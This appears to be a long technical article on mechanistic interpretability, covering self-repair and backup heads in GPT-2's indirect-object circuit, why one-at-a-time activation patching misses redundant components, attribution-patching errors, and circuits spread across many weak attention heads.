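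Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging may still be partly right. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 takes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect, and they don't know why training produces such heads. Copy suppression also seems to matter outside the IOI task. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a 2025 reproducibility study, examined prompts that contradict facts a model has learned, and found that heads favouring the true answer do so through general copy suppression.

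### What the backup heads respond to

The backup name movers raise the score of the name they attend to, so copy suppression doesn't explain them. They attend to "Mary" less when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend to "Mary" more and copy it.

McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backups detect that the model is already predicting "Mary". They took the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary" and removed it from what later heads use to decide where to attend. This made little difference to most backups, so those must be responding to something else in the name movers' output, which the researchers didn't identify.

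Rushing and Nanda suggest that other heads may compensate because the removed head's work is left undone. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer corrects the errors that remain in the answer represented in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name, and once one has done so, no error is left for the others to correct. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium contributed less when they added three times its own output to its input, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have replacements of this kind, and Rushing and Nanda present the hypothesis as speculative.

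### Opposition that was already there

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed a single explanation for self-repair. They argue that a later unit's contribution varies linearly with the strength of an earlier signal, in both intact and damaged models. If the slope is negative, the unit opposes the signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. This looks like compensation even though nothing has switched on.

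An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it compares only two states of the model and any two points lie on a line. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps, scaled so that +1 is its normal value and −1 is its value for the opposite answer. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) to judge statements true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict, and these provided the signal.

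The researchers then measured later units, mostly single neurons. They had chosen these from the weights alone, because each one strongly promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". At each signal strength they replaced a unit's value with its value on the partner statement, where the signal was equally strong but opposite, and recorded how much the right verdict's lead shrank. They fitted the results with

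contribution = a + b × strength

A unit with a negative b is a counterweight, and one with a positive b is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For one neuron in Mistral, a is −0.39 and b is −0.40. At normal signal strength its contribution is −0.79, so it opposes the right verdict. When the signal is neutralised, at strength 0, its contribution is −0.39, so it still opposes the right verdict, but about half as strongly. A researcher who saw only the rise of 0.40 might conclude that the neuron had begun to support the right verdict.

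Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not hold for other units in the models, since the researchers picked units with a clear connection to truth or falsehood. Lines fitted at strengths +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points did better, so the response is smooth but not exactly straight. Beyond −1 it usually flattens out. The experiment is good evidence that these units were already responding to the signal in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other components that are inactive until the model is damaged.

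This account may also explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda found. Resample ablation sets the signal to a different strength on each draw, so a counterweight's response changes too.

### The same test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the source of the signal and swapping the two names to reverse it. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights: negative name mover 10.7, name mover 10.0 and five heads that the researchers label as backups. One of the five, head 11.6, isn't on Wang and colleagues' list of eight, but Gong and colleagues singled it out as one of two likely additions.

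Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response. It receives much of the signal through 10.7, and its response became nearly straight when the researchers controlled 10.7 along with the name movers.

Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. This is a problem for the account, because they are two of the four backups that behave most like name movers. The design of the test may explain the result. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers write but keeps whatever their outputs share across names, so a backup that responds to whether any name has been copied would look unresponsive.

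The count of seven also depends on the method. When the researchers left out the measurement at normal strength, two of the ten heads no longer qualified, and one head that the signal couldn't reach qualified instead. When they chose the replacement values another way, all ten qualified. The evidence is strong for head 10.7 but only suggestive for the backups.

### Two estimates of the rescaling effect

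Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change they saw. This figure measures something different from the earlier estimate of about 30%, so the two need not conflict.

| | About 30% | At most 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Shift a signal towards, or past, its value for the opposite answer |
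| Percentage of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The change in a later neuron's contribution |
| Kind of figure | Average over heads and tokens, with limits at 0% and 100% | Largest value for three example neurons, one per model |

Deleting a head's output tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream. Replacing a signal with its opposite needn't do so, because the replacement is about the same size, or larger if it goes past the opposite value. Rescaling also can't explain why a neuron that opposed the verdict came to support it when the signal was reversed strongly enough, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number can't change its sign.

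Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't apply to deletion. Most circuit studies use deletion or something close to it, so the 30% figure is the more relevant warning for them. Counterweights also can't be the whole explanation of self-repair, because rescaling repairs part of the loss even in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no later unit can act as a counterweight.

### Does a backup head belong to the circuit?

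If a circuit is meant to explain how GPT-2 small completes ordinary IOI sentences, there is a good argument for leaving out a head that does nothing until another head is removed. Ablation can put the model into states that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that its behavior there may be an artifact of the intervention, as it is with rescaling. A list of components that respond to ablation also depends on what was ablated. The neurons that compensate for a single head change from one text to the next, and counting every unit that responds would put a large part of the last layer in the circuit.

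Wang and colleagues' own criteria support including the backups. A circuit without them fails the completeness test once the name movers are removed, and under the minimality test a head can be included for the effect it has after other heads have been removed. Including the backups is also useful in practice, because someone who wants to stop a model from doing something by disabling a few components needs to know what will take over.

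McGrath and colleagues frame the same problem in terms of responsibility. They ask whether only the component that acts in the intact model is responsible for the answer, or whether a backup that could produce the same answer is partly responsible too. They suggest looking to formal theories of actual causation, which address how to decide which event caused an outcome.

Gong and colleagues found, however, that the IOI backups as a group already add to the logit difference with the name movers in place, so the premise of the dispute is wrong for them. Rushing and Nanda report that backups also copy names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes their role in this task better than it describes what they do in general. Head 10.7 belongs in a description of the circuit even more clearly, since it lowers the right answer's score on every normal run of the task. A description that omits these heads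 is inaccurate for the intact model as well as the damaged one.

So a better first test is whether a head raises or lowers the answer's score in the intact model. If it does, it belongs in the main circuit, however it behaves after an ablation. Heads that respond only when other components are removed can go in a separate group, with a note of which components the researcher removed and what replaced their output. It also helps to measure each name's score as well as the difference between them, because heads that copy both names, such as 10.2 and 11.9, seem to have almost no effect when only the difference is measured.

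## Why patching one component at a time misses alternatives

A patching experiment can measure a head's effect correctly and still give a researcher no reason to include that head in the circuit, because the effect depends on what the other heads are doing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways components can jointly feed a later one: AND, OR and adder gates. It attributes most incomplete circuits to OR gates.

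### AND, OR and adder gates

Suppose heads A and B feed one MLP. Each head adds 1 to the MLP's input on a clean prompt and 0 when a researcher corrupts that head, and x is the sum of their contributions. The MLP acts as an AND gate if it outputs max(0, x − 1), which is 1 only when both heads are active. It acts as an OR gate if it outputs 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is 1 when at least one head is active. An adder outputs x, and in Chen and colleagues' version B contributes 1.5 instead of 1.

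| Gate | Both heads clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Neither clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adder | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads clean and corrupts one. Corrupting either head lowers the AND gate's output from 1 to 0 and the adder's by 1 or 1.5, but the OR gate's output stays at 1, so both of its heads look irrelevant. Denoising starts with both heads corrupted and restores one. Restoring either head of the OR gate raises its output from 0 to 1, but the AND gate's output stays at 0, so its heads look irrelevant instead. Zero ablation and mean ablation also start from a clean run, so they miss the same heads as noising.

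Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary AND gate in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effects of the earlier steps. Knowing that a late component alone can restore the answer therefore reveals little about how the model produced that component's input.

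### What different searches keep

Automated searches run many of these tests in sequence. A greedy search removes one edge at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. On the OR gate, removing A has no effect, so the search leaves A out. Removing B then changes the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Either way, it returns only one of the two inputs.

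Other searches estimate every edge's effect from the gradient in the clean run. When both heads are active, a small change to either one doesn't change the OR gate's output, so the estimate is zero for both A and B, and the search keeps neither. A third type of search gives every edge an adjustable weight, called a mask, and trains the masks to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible. Because one input is enough to keep the OR gate on, the training drops the other. Which one it drops depends on the masks' starting values.

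| Search | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal | All inputs | One input | One input | All inputs |
| Gradient estimates | All inputs | None | None | All inputs |
| Learned masks | All inputs | One input | One input | All inputs |

Chen and colleagues ran one method of each type on the toy gates, and the table shows their results. All three methods recover every input of an adder in both directions.

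Most published methods use noising, and most prefer small circuits. Together, these choices tend to exclude redundant heads. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model perfectly needs every input of each AND gate and adder but only one input of each OR gate, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size favors circuits without the alternatives.

### Patching in both directions

Chen and colleagues address this by measuring an edge's effect in both directions and adding the two. In the toy model, each OR head then scores 0 + 1, each AND head scores 1 + 0, and the adder's heads score 2 and 3, so none of them looks irrelevant. The search needs roughly twice as many runs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how further training affects circuits, uses the same combination.

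They tried it in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and two others, in which the model has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year and follow "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. To test completeness, they deleted the circuit from the model and measured how badly the rest performed, which is simpler than Wang and colleagues' comparison of many subsets. If the circuit is missing an OR input, that input remains after the deletion, and the rest performs better than it would if the circuit were complete.

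Deleting the circuits from the combined search did more damage than deleting those from noising alone. The difference was largest for the gradient method, which had been missing OR gates altogether. Faithfulness clearly improved for the gradient method but hardly changed for the others. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe the contribution as mainly theoretical. But faithfulness is a poor measure of what the combined search adds, because a circuit needs only one input per OR gate to be faithful.

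The two searches also let a researcher label the edges. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an adder. The two circuits have to be about the same size, or the larger one will contain adder edges that the smaller one lacks, and these will be mislabeled. With greedy searches and learned masks, noising keeps one input of each OR gate. Denoising finds that input too, so the rule would mislabel it as an adder edge.

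The measured share of each gate type depends heavily on the search method. The greedy method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and adder edges. The gradient and mask methods found far fewer OR edges, and the mask method also found few AND edges. Both methods favour edges with large individual effects, whereas the inputs of an AND or OR gate share a single effect. These proportions therefore don't measure how much of GPT-2 small is redundant. Adder gates contributed most to the output on all three tasks.

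In the IOI circuit, inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different jobs. For instance, an induction head needed both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. Inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. So when a researcher has found one input to a suspected OR gate, the first place to look for others is among heads that behave like it.

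### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone patched a neural network. Activation patching relies on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has inherited the known weaknesses of this idea along with its benefits.

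One weakness of the counterfactual test is overdetermination, where each of two causes is enough to produce the effect. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and it would have broken without Billy's, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. Noising one component at a time misses both components of an OR gate for the same reason, because either one is enough to produce the output.

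In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller puts backup heads in this category and says that ordinary ablation will find the primary head but not the backup. Ablation finds the primary head only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would preserve the output, just as Billy's rock would still break the bottle without Suzy's. Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups to a leaky OR gate, in which some of the primary's effect remains visible. In the IOI circuit, very little of the primary heads' effect remained visible, but Wang and colleagues still found the name movers with path patching, which froze the other heads so that backups could not compensate.

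Denoising handles overdetermination much better than it handles preemption. It copies a head's output from the clean run. If the primary head suppressed the backup in that run, the backup's copied output is weak, and restoring it has little effect. A better way to find a backup is to remove the primary head and search again, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers. Mueller also suggests injecting a high activation into an inactive component to see whether it can produce the behaviour.

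It is unclear how often language models contain true overdetermination. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each can be detected on its own. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues report in GPT-2 small are some evidence of overdetermination, since removing one edge of such a gate barely changed the output. But they had labelled these edges as OR because noising had missed them, so a small effect was expected.

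Patching one component at a time keeps the search manageable but misses some components, and Mueller argues that these omissions may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search that misses redundant components will keep missing the same kinds of information.

### Effects that do not carry along a chain

Mueller's other problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. In one example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life, since the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

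The same can happen in a network. Suppose component A activates component B, which adds 1 to the right answer's score, but A also subtracts 1 from that score by another route. Patching B changes the answer, but patching A doesn't, because its two effects cancel. If we judge every component by its effect on the final answer, we will keep B and drop A, and the resulting diagram won't show where B's information comes from. The opposite mistake is to assume that A must affect the output because there are arrows from A to B and from B to the output.

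The inference is safe if every route from A to the output passes through B, and A can set B to any value B can take. Mueller thinks few heads or neurons meet this condition, because so many parallel routes connect one layer to another. The residual stream as a whole is such a bottleneck, but it is too coarse a unit to explain much.

Mueller gives an example of what patching one component at a time can miss, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had published a circuit for continuing a numbered list, such as predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network picks out of the model's layers. One feature in layer 3 promotes the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming edges in the published graph, so the graph didn't show what activated it.

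Mueller reran the same method, but measured the activation of that layer 3 feature instead of the logit difference between two possible next tokens. The new graph contained features and edges missing from the first. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, features in the next detect lists of numbers in any order, and features in the one after that detect increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with features for commas in general and narrows to commas in lists of numbers.

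This is a single case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The new graph also included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the chosen texts more than how the model counts. Keeping every local influence would soon make a graph unreadable. But the check is easy to repeat. When an important component has no visible source, an analyst can make its activation the target and search again from there.

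### ACDC and the IOI circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, the best-known early attempt to automate the search, in 2023. ACDC is a greedy method that deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold.

In the IOI result shown in the paper, ACDC kept nine of the model's 144 heads. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had documented, and they were enough to perform the task. The run took eight minutes on one GPU. This was an impressive check on the earlier work, but it missed 17 of the documented heads, including both negative name movers. The paper is inconsistent about the previous-token heads, which are listed among the nine in one passage and among the omissions in another.

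With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of the 32,923 edges. The result now included the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, but also heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The paper calls these extraneous, but it also warns that human researchers probably leave important edges out of their circuits, so some of the extra heads may belong in the circuit.

The negative heads are hard to find for a different reason from the inputs of an OR gate. Removing a negative head raises the logit difference, which counts as an improvement when ACDC is set to preserve a high logit difference. With that setting, ACDC missed these heads at every threshold. The displayed result used KL divergence instead, which measures how far the predictions move in any direction and so can detect the loss of a negative head. The choice of measure also affected how well ACDC recovered the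 documented IOI edges overall, with a ROC-AUC of 0.87 for KL divergence and 0.59 for logit difference.

The paper also reports the OR-gate problem in a toy model like the one above. ACDC kept one of the two inputs, a gradient method kept neither, and a mask method kept one input along with several irrelevant nodes. On a task about repeated sequences, ACDC's results depended on the order in which it tested the heads.

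### What gradient estimates miss

Greedy searches are too slow for the largest models. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways the estimate misses components that ordinary patching would find.

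The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one scores 6 higher than the other. The head gives it a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted prompt makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about 0.5. But the curve of weight against score is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a change of only 0.015. The curve is also flat where the weight is near 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small weight α becomes large only once the score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%. Kramár and colleagues' correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It adds less computation than two forward passes.

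The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later components, so its true effect is 0.2. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.0, the total estimate is zero and the component drops out of the ranking. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates, which requires a backward pass for each layer. The method helps most with a single pair of prompts, because the cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt and averaging over many prompts already removes much of the problem.

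Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to the rest of the network responding nonlinearly to the patch. They correct for this with a second-order term, which they apply in several steps when the change is large. On the IOI task in GPT-2, a five-step correction cut the average error for the five most important components from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 20% to 3.5%. On factual recall, the error in Llama fell only from 53% to 49%.

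One of the recovered heads is 4.11, which Wang and colleagues list as a previous-token head. It ranks 7th in GPT-2 by its true effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it to 12th. The corrected ranking recovered all 20 of the top heads, while the uncorrected ranking recovered 95% of them.

These are real gains, but "true effect" here means the effect of patching one component by itself. An input to an OR gate has a true effect of zero under noising, so it would be left out even if the estimate were perfect. Zhang and Wang state that their method does not address completeness.

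### Choosing a direction and testing pairs

Noising is the better first search when a behaviour seems to depend on a series of steps, and denoising is better when several heads seem to do the same job. A researcher rarely knows in advance which case applies, so it is worth running both, even though that takes twice the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using prompts that differ only narrowly at this stage, because this makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend corrupting everything outside it at once, on a wide range of prompts. That test can pass even when the circuit leaves out an alternative, so it doesn't replace denoising.

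Heads that show an effect under denoising but not under noising are the best candidates for testing in pairs. The researcher measures the effect of corrupting both heads at once, then subtracts the effects of corrupting each one alone. In the toy model, the OR gate gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, the AND gate gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the adder gives 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0. A positive result means that when only one head was corrupted, the other compensated for it.

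Testing pairs can also expose components that don't belong in the circuit. If two heads cancel each other exactly, removing either one spoils the answer, but removing both does not. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), a theoretical paper with experiments on vision models, shows that a greedy search can keep such a pair even if it repeats its tests until no single component can be removed. Repeating the tests can take a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components, while a single pass takes one test per component.

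Testing every pair is rarely feasible beyond the heads of a small model. Even GPT-2 small has about 540 million pairs of edges. Second-order gradients don't avoid the problem, since Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring all the interactions among n components would take on the order of n² extra computations. A shortlist of 20 heads has only 190 pairs, so it is the sensible place to start.

Without a shortlist, a researcher can patch random subsets of components and compare the runs that patch a given head with those that don't. Kramár and colleagues use this method to put an upper limit on the effect of any single component they may have missed, and they treat interactions between components as a source of bias. That bias is useful for finding OR gates. If each run corrupts a random tenth of the components, a head's partner is corrupted in about a tenth of the runs that corrupt the head,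 so the head's measured effect is about a tenth of the gate's full effect instead of zero. Detecting an effect this small takes many runs.

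## Groups of heads that are too weak to notice one by one

A search can also miss heads because each one has only a small effect, even if nothing compensates for its removal. Most searches keep a component only when removing it changes the answer by more than a threshold. Suppose that 24 heads each add 0.05 to the logit difference and the threshold is 0.1. A researcher who ablates them one at a time will discard all 24, although together they contribute 1.2. A greedy search that compares each removal with the circuit left by the previous one can also delete them all, because each step lowers the logit difference by only 0.05. Lowering the threshold would keep these heads, but it would also admit heads whose apparent effect is only measurement error.

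### Labelling sentences from examples

The clearest case comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. Each prompt lists up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label. The paper tests three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). It measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. For one-token labels, the margin equals the logit difference. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one.

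In Qwen3-4B, about twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the residual stream at its label. At the final arrow, about ninety reader heads in later layers attend to the labels whose sentences match the class of the new sentence, and copy those labels. Copier heads in the last six layers turn much of what the readers copy into label scores. A direction in the residual stream acts as a gate on the readers. It signals whether any label has appeared twice, and without that signal the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt. About two dozen brake heads lower the score of the most recent label, much as negative name movers lower the score of a name in the IOI circuit.

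### A census that found almost nothing

Gao and Gao mean-ablated each of the 288 heads in the last twelve layers of Llama-3.2-3B, one at a time, at the final arrow. No single ablation changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of the ablations changed it by less than about 0.03. A search with a threshold of 0.03 would have kept at most 17 heads.

The researchers then ranked the heads by these small effects and, on newly generated prompts, removed the top-ranked ones together. Removing the 24 heads that individually lowered the margin most raised it by 1.90 nats, while removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.12. The pattern was the same in Qwen.

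| Heads removed | Largest effect of one head | Effect of the group | Effect of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 brakes, Llama | +0.12 | +1.90 | +0.12 |
| 20 readers, Llama | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes, Qwen | +0.13 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers, Qwen | −0.09 | −0.74 | +0.02 |

Simple addition could explain much of this, since two dozen small effects can add up to a large one. But the heads also interact, as the name movers and their backups do. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, the effects of removing the unnamed heads one at a time nearly cancelled, summing to −0.01 nats on one set of labels, while removing them together lowered the margin by 0.36. Some of these heads had made the right answer less likely, so removing one of them alone helped, but it no longer helped once the others were gone.

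### How many heads an answer needs

Gao and Gao explain the large groups by how little each head can write. The margin is the sum of the components' direct contributions. Suppose that a head gives a share m of its attention to the labels. Let Δv be the difference between its value vectors for the two labels, W the matrix that converts values into the head's output, w the direction that the final matrix uses to compare the two labels, and ρ the rescaling factor. The head's direct contribution to the margin is at most

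m × |W Δv| × |w| / ρ

and it reaches this limit only if its output points exactly along w. If no head can contribute more than β, then n heads can contribute at most nβ, so a margin of M needs at least M/β heads. No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore needs 1.3/0.2 = 6.5, which means at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs only four, because one head can go from +0.2 to −0.2 and so account for 0.4.

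This bound is a minimum, and the real numbers of heads are much higher. The average margin on ordinary prompts with twelve examples was 0.68 nats, for which the bound requires four heads. Switching the class of the new sentence changed the margin by 1.33 nats, and it took 14 heads to account for half of the direct change and 46 to account for 80%.

The bound also applies only to direct effects, and the readers work mostly through later components. Attention heads in the readers' layers contributed 0.14 nats directly, compared with 0.66 from the last six layers. The formula doesn't rule out one reader supplying all the copiers, but removing the readers one at a time never lowered the margin by more than 0.09, which is evidence against it.

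Gao and Gao tested the bound by removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last six layers. They expected the margin to fall by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval that included zero, and they count this as weak support.

### From 67 heads to 189

To check whether they had found enough of the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head at the final arrow except the ones they had named in Qwen. They kept the late MLPs and ran the rest of the prompt normally, so the test covers how the model reads the labels but not how the writers prepare them.

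The first version of the test kept 67 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with their averages over ordinary text. The margin fell from 0.55 to −0.88 nats for labels like "foo" and "bar", and from 1.13 to −0.79 for labels like "quil" and "zorp". Keeping 67 random heads, or none, gave about the same results. The problem was the replacement values, which were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over the task prompts were. With about a thousand heads replaced at once, the later layers received an input unlike anything they normally process, so the researchers couldn't use the test to tell a good set of heads from a bad one.

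Gao and Gao then took the replacement values from other prompts of the same kind. At first, they mistakenly took each replacement from the next prompt in the list. That prompt often had the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the heads that were supposed to be removed still carried information about the right answer. With this error, a circuit of 79 heads seemed to beat the full model by 0.49 nats on "foo" and "bar". Once they used prompts with the same pair of labels, the circuit did 0.28 nats worse than the full model.

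The 79 heads were the original 67, eight found by searching layers 20 to 27 head by head, and four from earlier layers. Four of the eight were readers that had ranked just below the original cutoff of twenty.

The researchers next tested prompts whose labels were real words, such as "animal" and "food", and found 73 more heads in layers 16 to 27 that passed their threshold of 0.03 nats. They expected at most ten more in the last eight layers but found 37. This brought the total to 189 of the model's 1,152 heads. On prompts with made-up labels, the added heads have similar attention patterns, but each has little effect on its own. Keeping all of them still greatly increased the circuit's margin on those prompts too.

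| Heads kept | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads kept 49% of the margin on one pair of labels and 59% on the other when the replacement values came from another single prompt. They kept 60% and 77% when the replacements were averages, so Gao and Gao's summary of about 60% is fair.

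### Why a circuit can beat its model

The 189 heads outperform the intact model because many of the heads left out of the circuit reduce the margin. Replacing all the unnamed heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 nats for "foo" and "bar" and by 0.99 for "quil" and "zorp". Replacing those in the last eight layers also raised it. Only replacing the unnamed heads in the first twenty layers lowered it, by 0.07 and 0.17 nats respectively.

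The way the researchers chose the heads probably contributed. They added each of the 73 heads because removing it lowered the margin, and this method tends to leave out heads that oppose the answer.

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, which is too generous if a circuit is supposed to behave like its model. The larger circuit is worse by Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, which counts a difference in either direction. On "foo" and "bar", the 79-head circuit is 0.28 nats from the full model and the 189-head circuit is 0.89 nats away. The larger circuit has enough heads to produce the answer, but it is missing much of what suppresses the answer in the full model.

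Other circuits overshoot too. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one type of misleading sentence scored 3.48 on a scale where 1 means matching the full model. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares two common metrics that treat overshooting differently. CPR rises with the circuit's performance even after it passes the model's, while CMD penalises any distance from the model. On a benchmark of twelve combinations of model and task, a method called MAttr scored well on CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot, and poorly on CMD.

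### Why there is no minimal set

Gao and Gao don't offer a minimal list of heads, because no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model and which heads matter depends on the labels. Any cutoff for the list would also be arbitrary. Of the 640 heads in Qwen's first twenty layers, 636 changed the margin by no more than 0.02 nats when removed alone. Yet with the 79 named heads left in place, replacing all the unnamed heads in those layers lowered the margin by 0.16 for "foo" and "bar" and by 0.29 for "quil" and "zorp". Gao and Gao describe this drop as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each.

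Gao and Gao therefore describe each large group by its job and by the direction it reads from or writes to in the residual stream, and check that this direction matters more than random ones. This is a sensible way to describe the heads that read from a direction, but it doesn't prove that a minimal set is impossible. Under Wang and colleagues' minimality test, a head can count as necessary once other heads have been removed, and Gao and Gao didn't run that test.

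### Why training spreads the work

The limit of 0.2 nats was measured in a trained model, so it can't explain why training left each head with so little influence. If weak output were the only obstacle, strengthening a few readers should make the others unnecessary. Gao and Gao tried this by doubling the outputs of heads 22.20, 24.21 and 29.11, which raised the margin on "quil" and "zorp" by 0.40 nats. Doubling the outputs of three random heads raised it by 0.04 nats.

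But the three could not replace the other seventeen readers tested. Removing the seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89, and multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four still left it 0.46 below normal. On "foo" and "bar", the same treatment only reduced the drop in the margin from 0.50 to 0.44. Multiplying by eight gave worse results. The researchers conclude that the seventeen carry information that the three lack, and they leave open why training spread the work this way. The experiment may understate what a few strong readers could do, because multiplying a head's output also amplifies everything else the head writes.

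In small models, a few heads can be enough. Gao and Gao trained a model with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the labelling task. It needed only one or two readers and reached margins of about 10 nats, so the design of attention heads does not limit them to 0.2 nats.

Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found something similar for the IOI task. The models had a single layer and no MLPs, and the sentences contained only a start marker, three names and a marker for the blank. With six possible names, there were 60 sequences. A model with one head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 0.5. A model with two heads and the same number of parameters always gave the right answer.

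The two heads divide the work in a simple way. One writes roughly the sum of the two names, and the other writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Adding these gives

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

so the wrong name cancels out. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2 small's circuit is so much larger because the model had to learn many tasks at once. This is plausible, but the two models differ in too many ways to test it. The small model saw every possible sequence during training, always in the same format, while GPT-2 small learned from varied text and has to handle names it meets in many kinds of sentence. The result shows that the basic logic needs very few heads. It doesn't show which of these differences makes a model use more.

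Evidence from larger models is also inconclusive. Gao and Gao searched four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and found that the strongest reader's effect fell from 22% of the margin in the smallest to 15% in the largest. In order of model size, they found 70, 48, 89 and 103 readers. But they searched 640 heads in each of the two larger models and 288 in each of the two smaller ones, so readers did not become a larger share of the heads searched.

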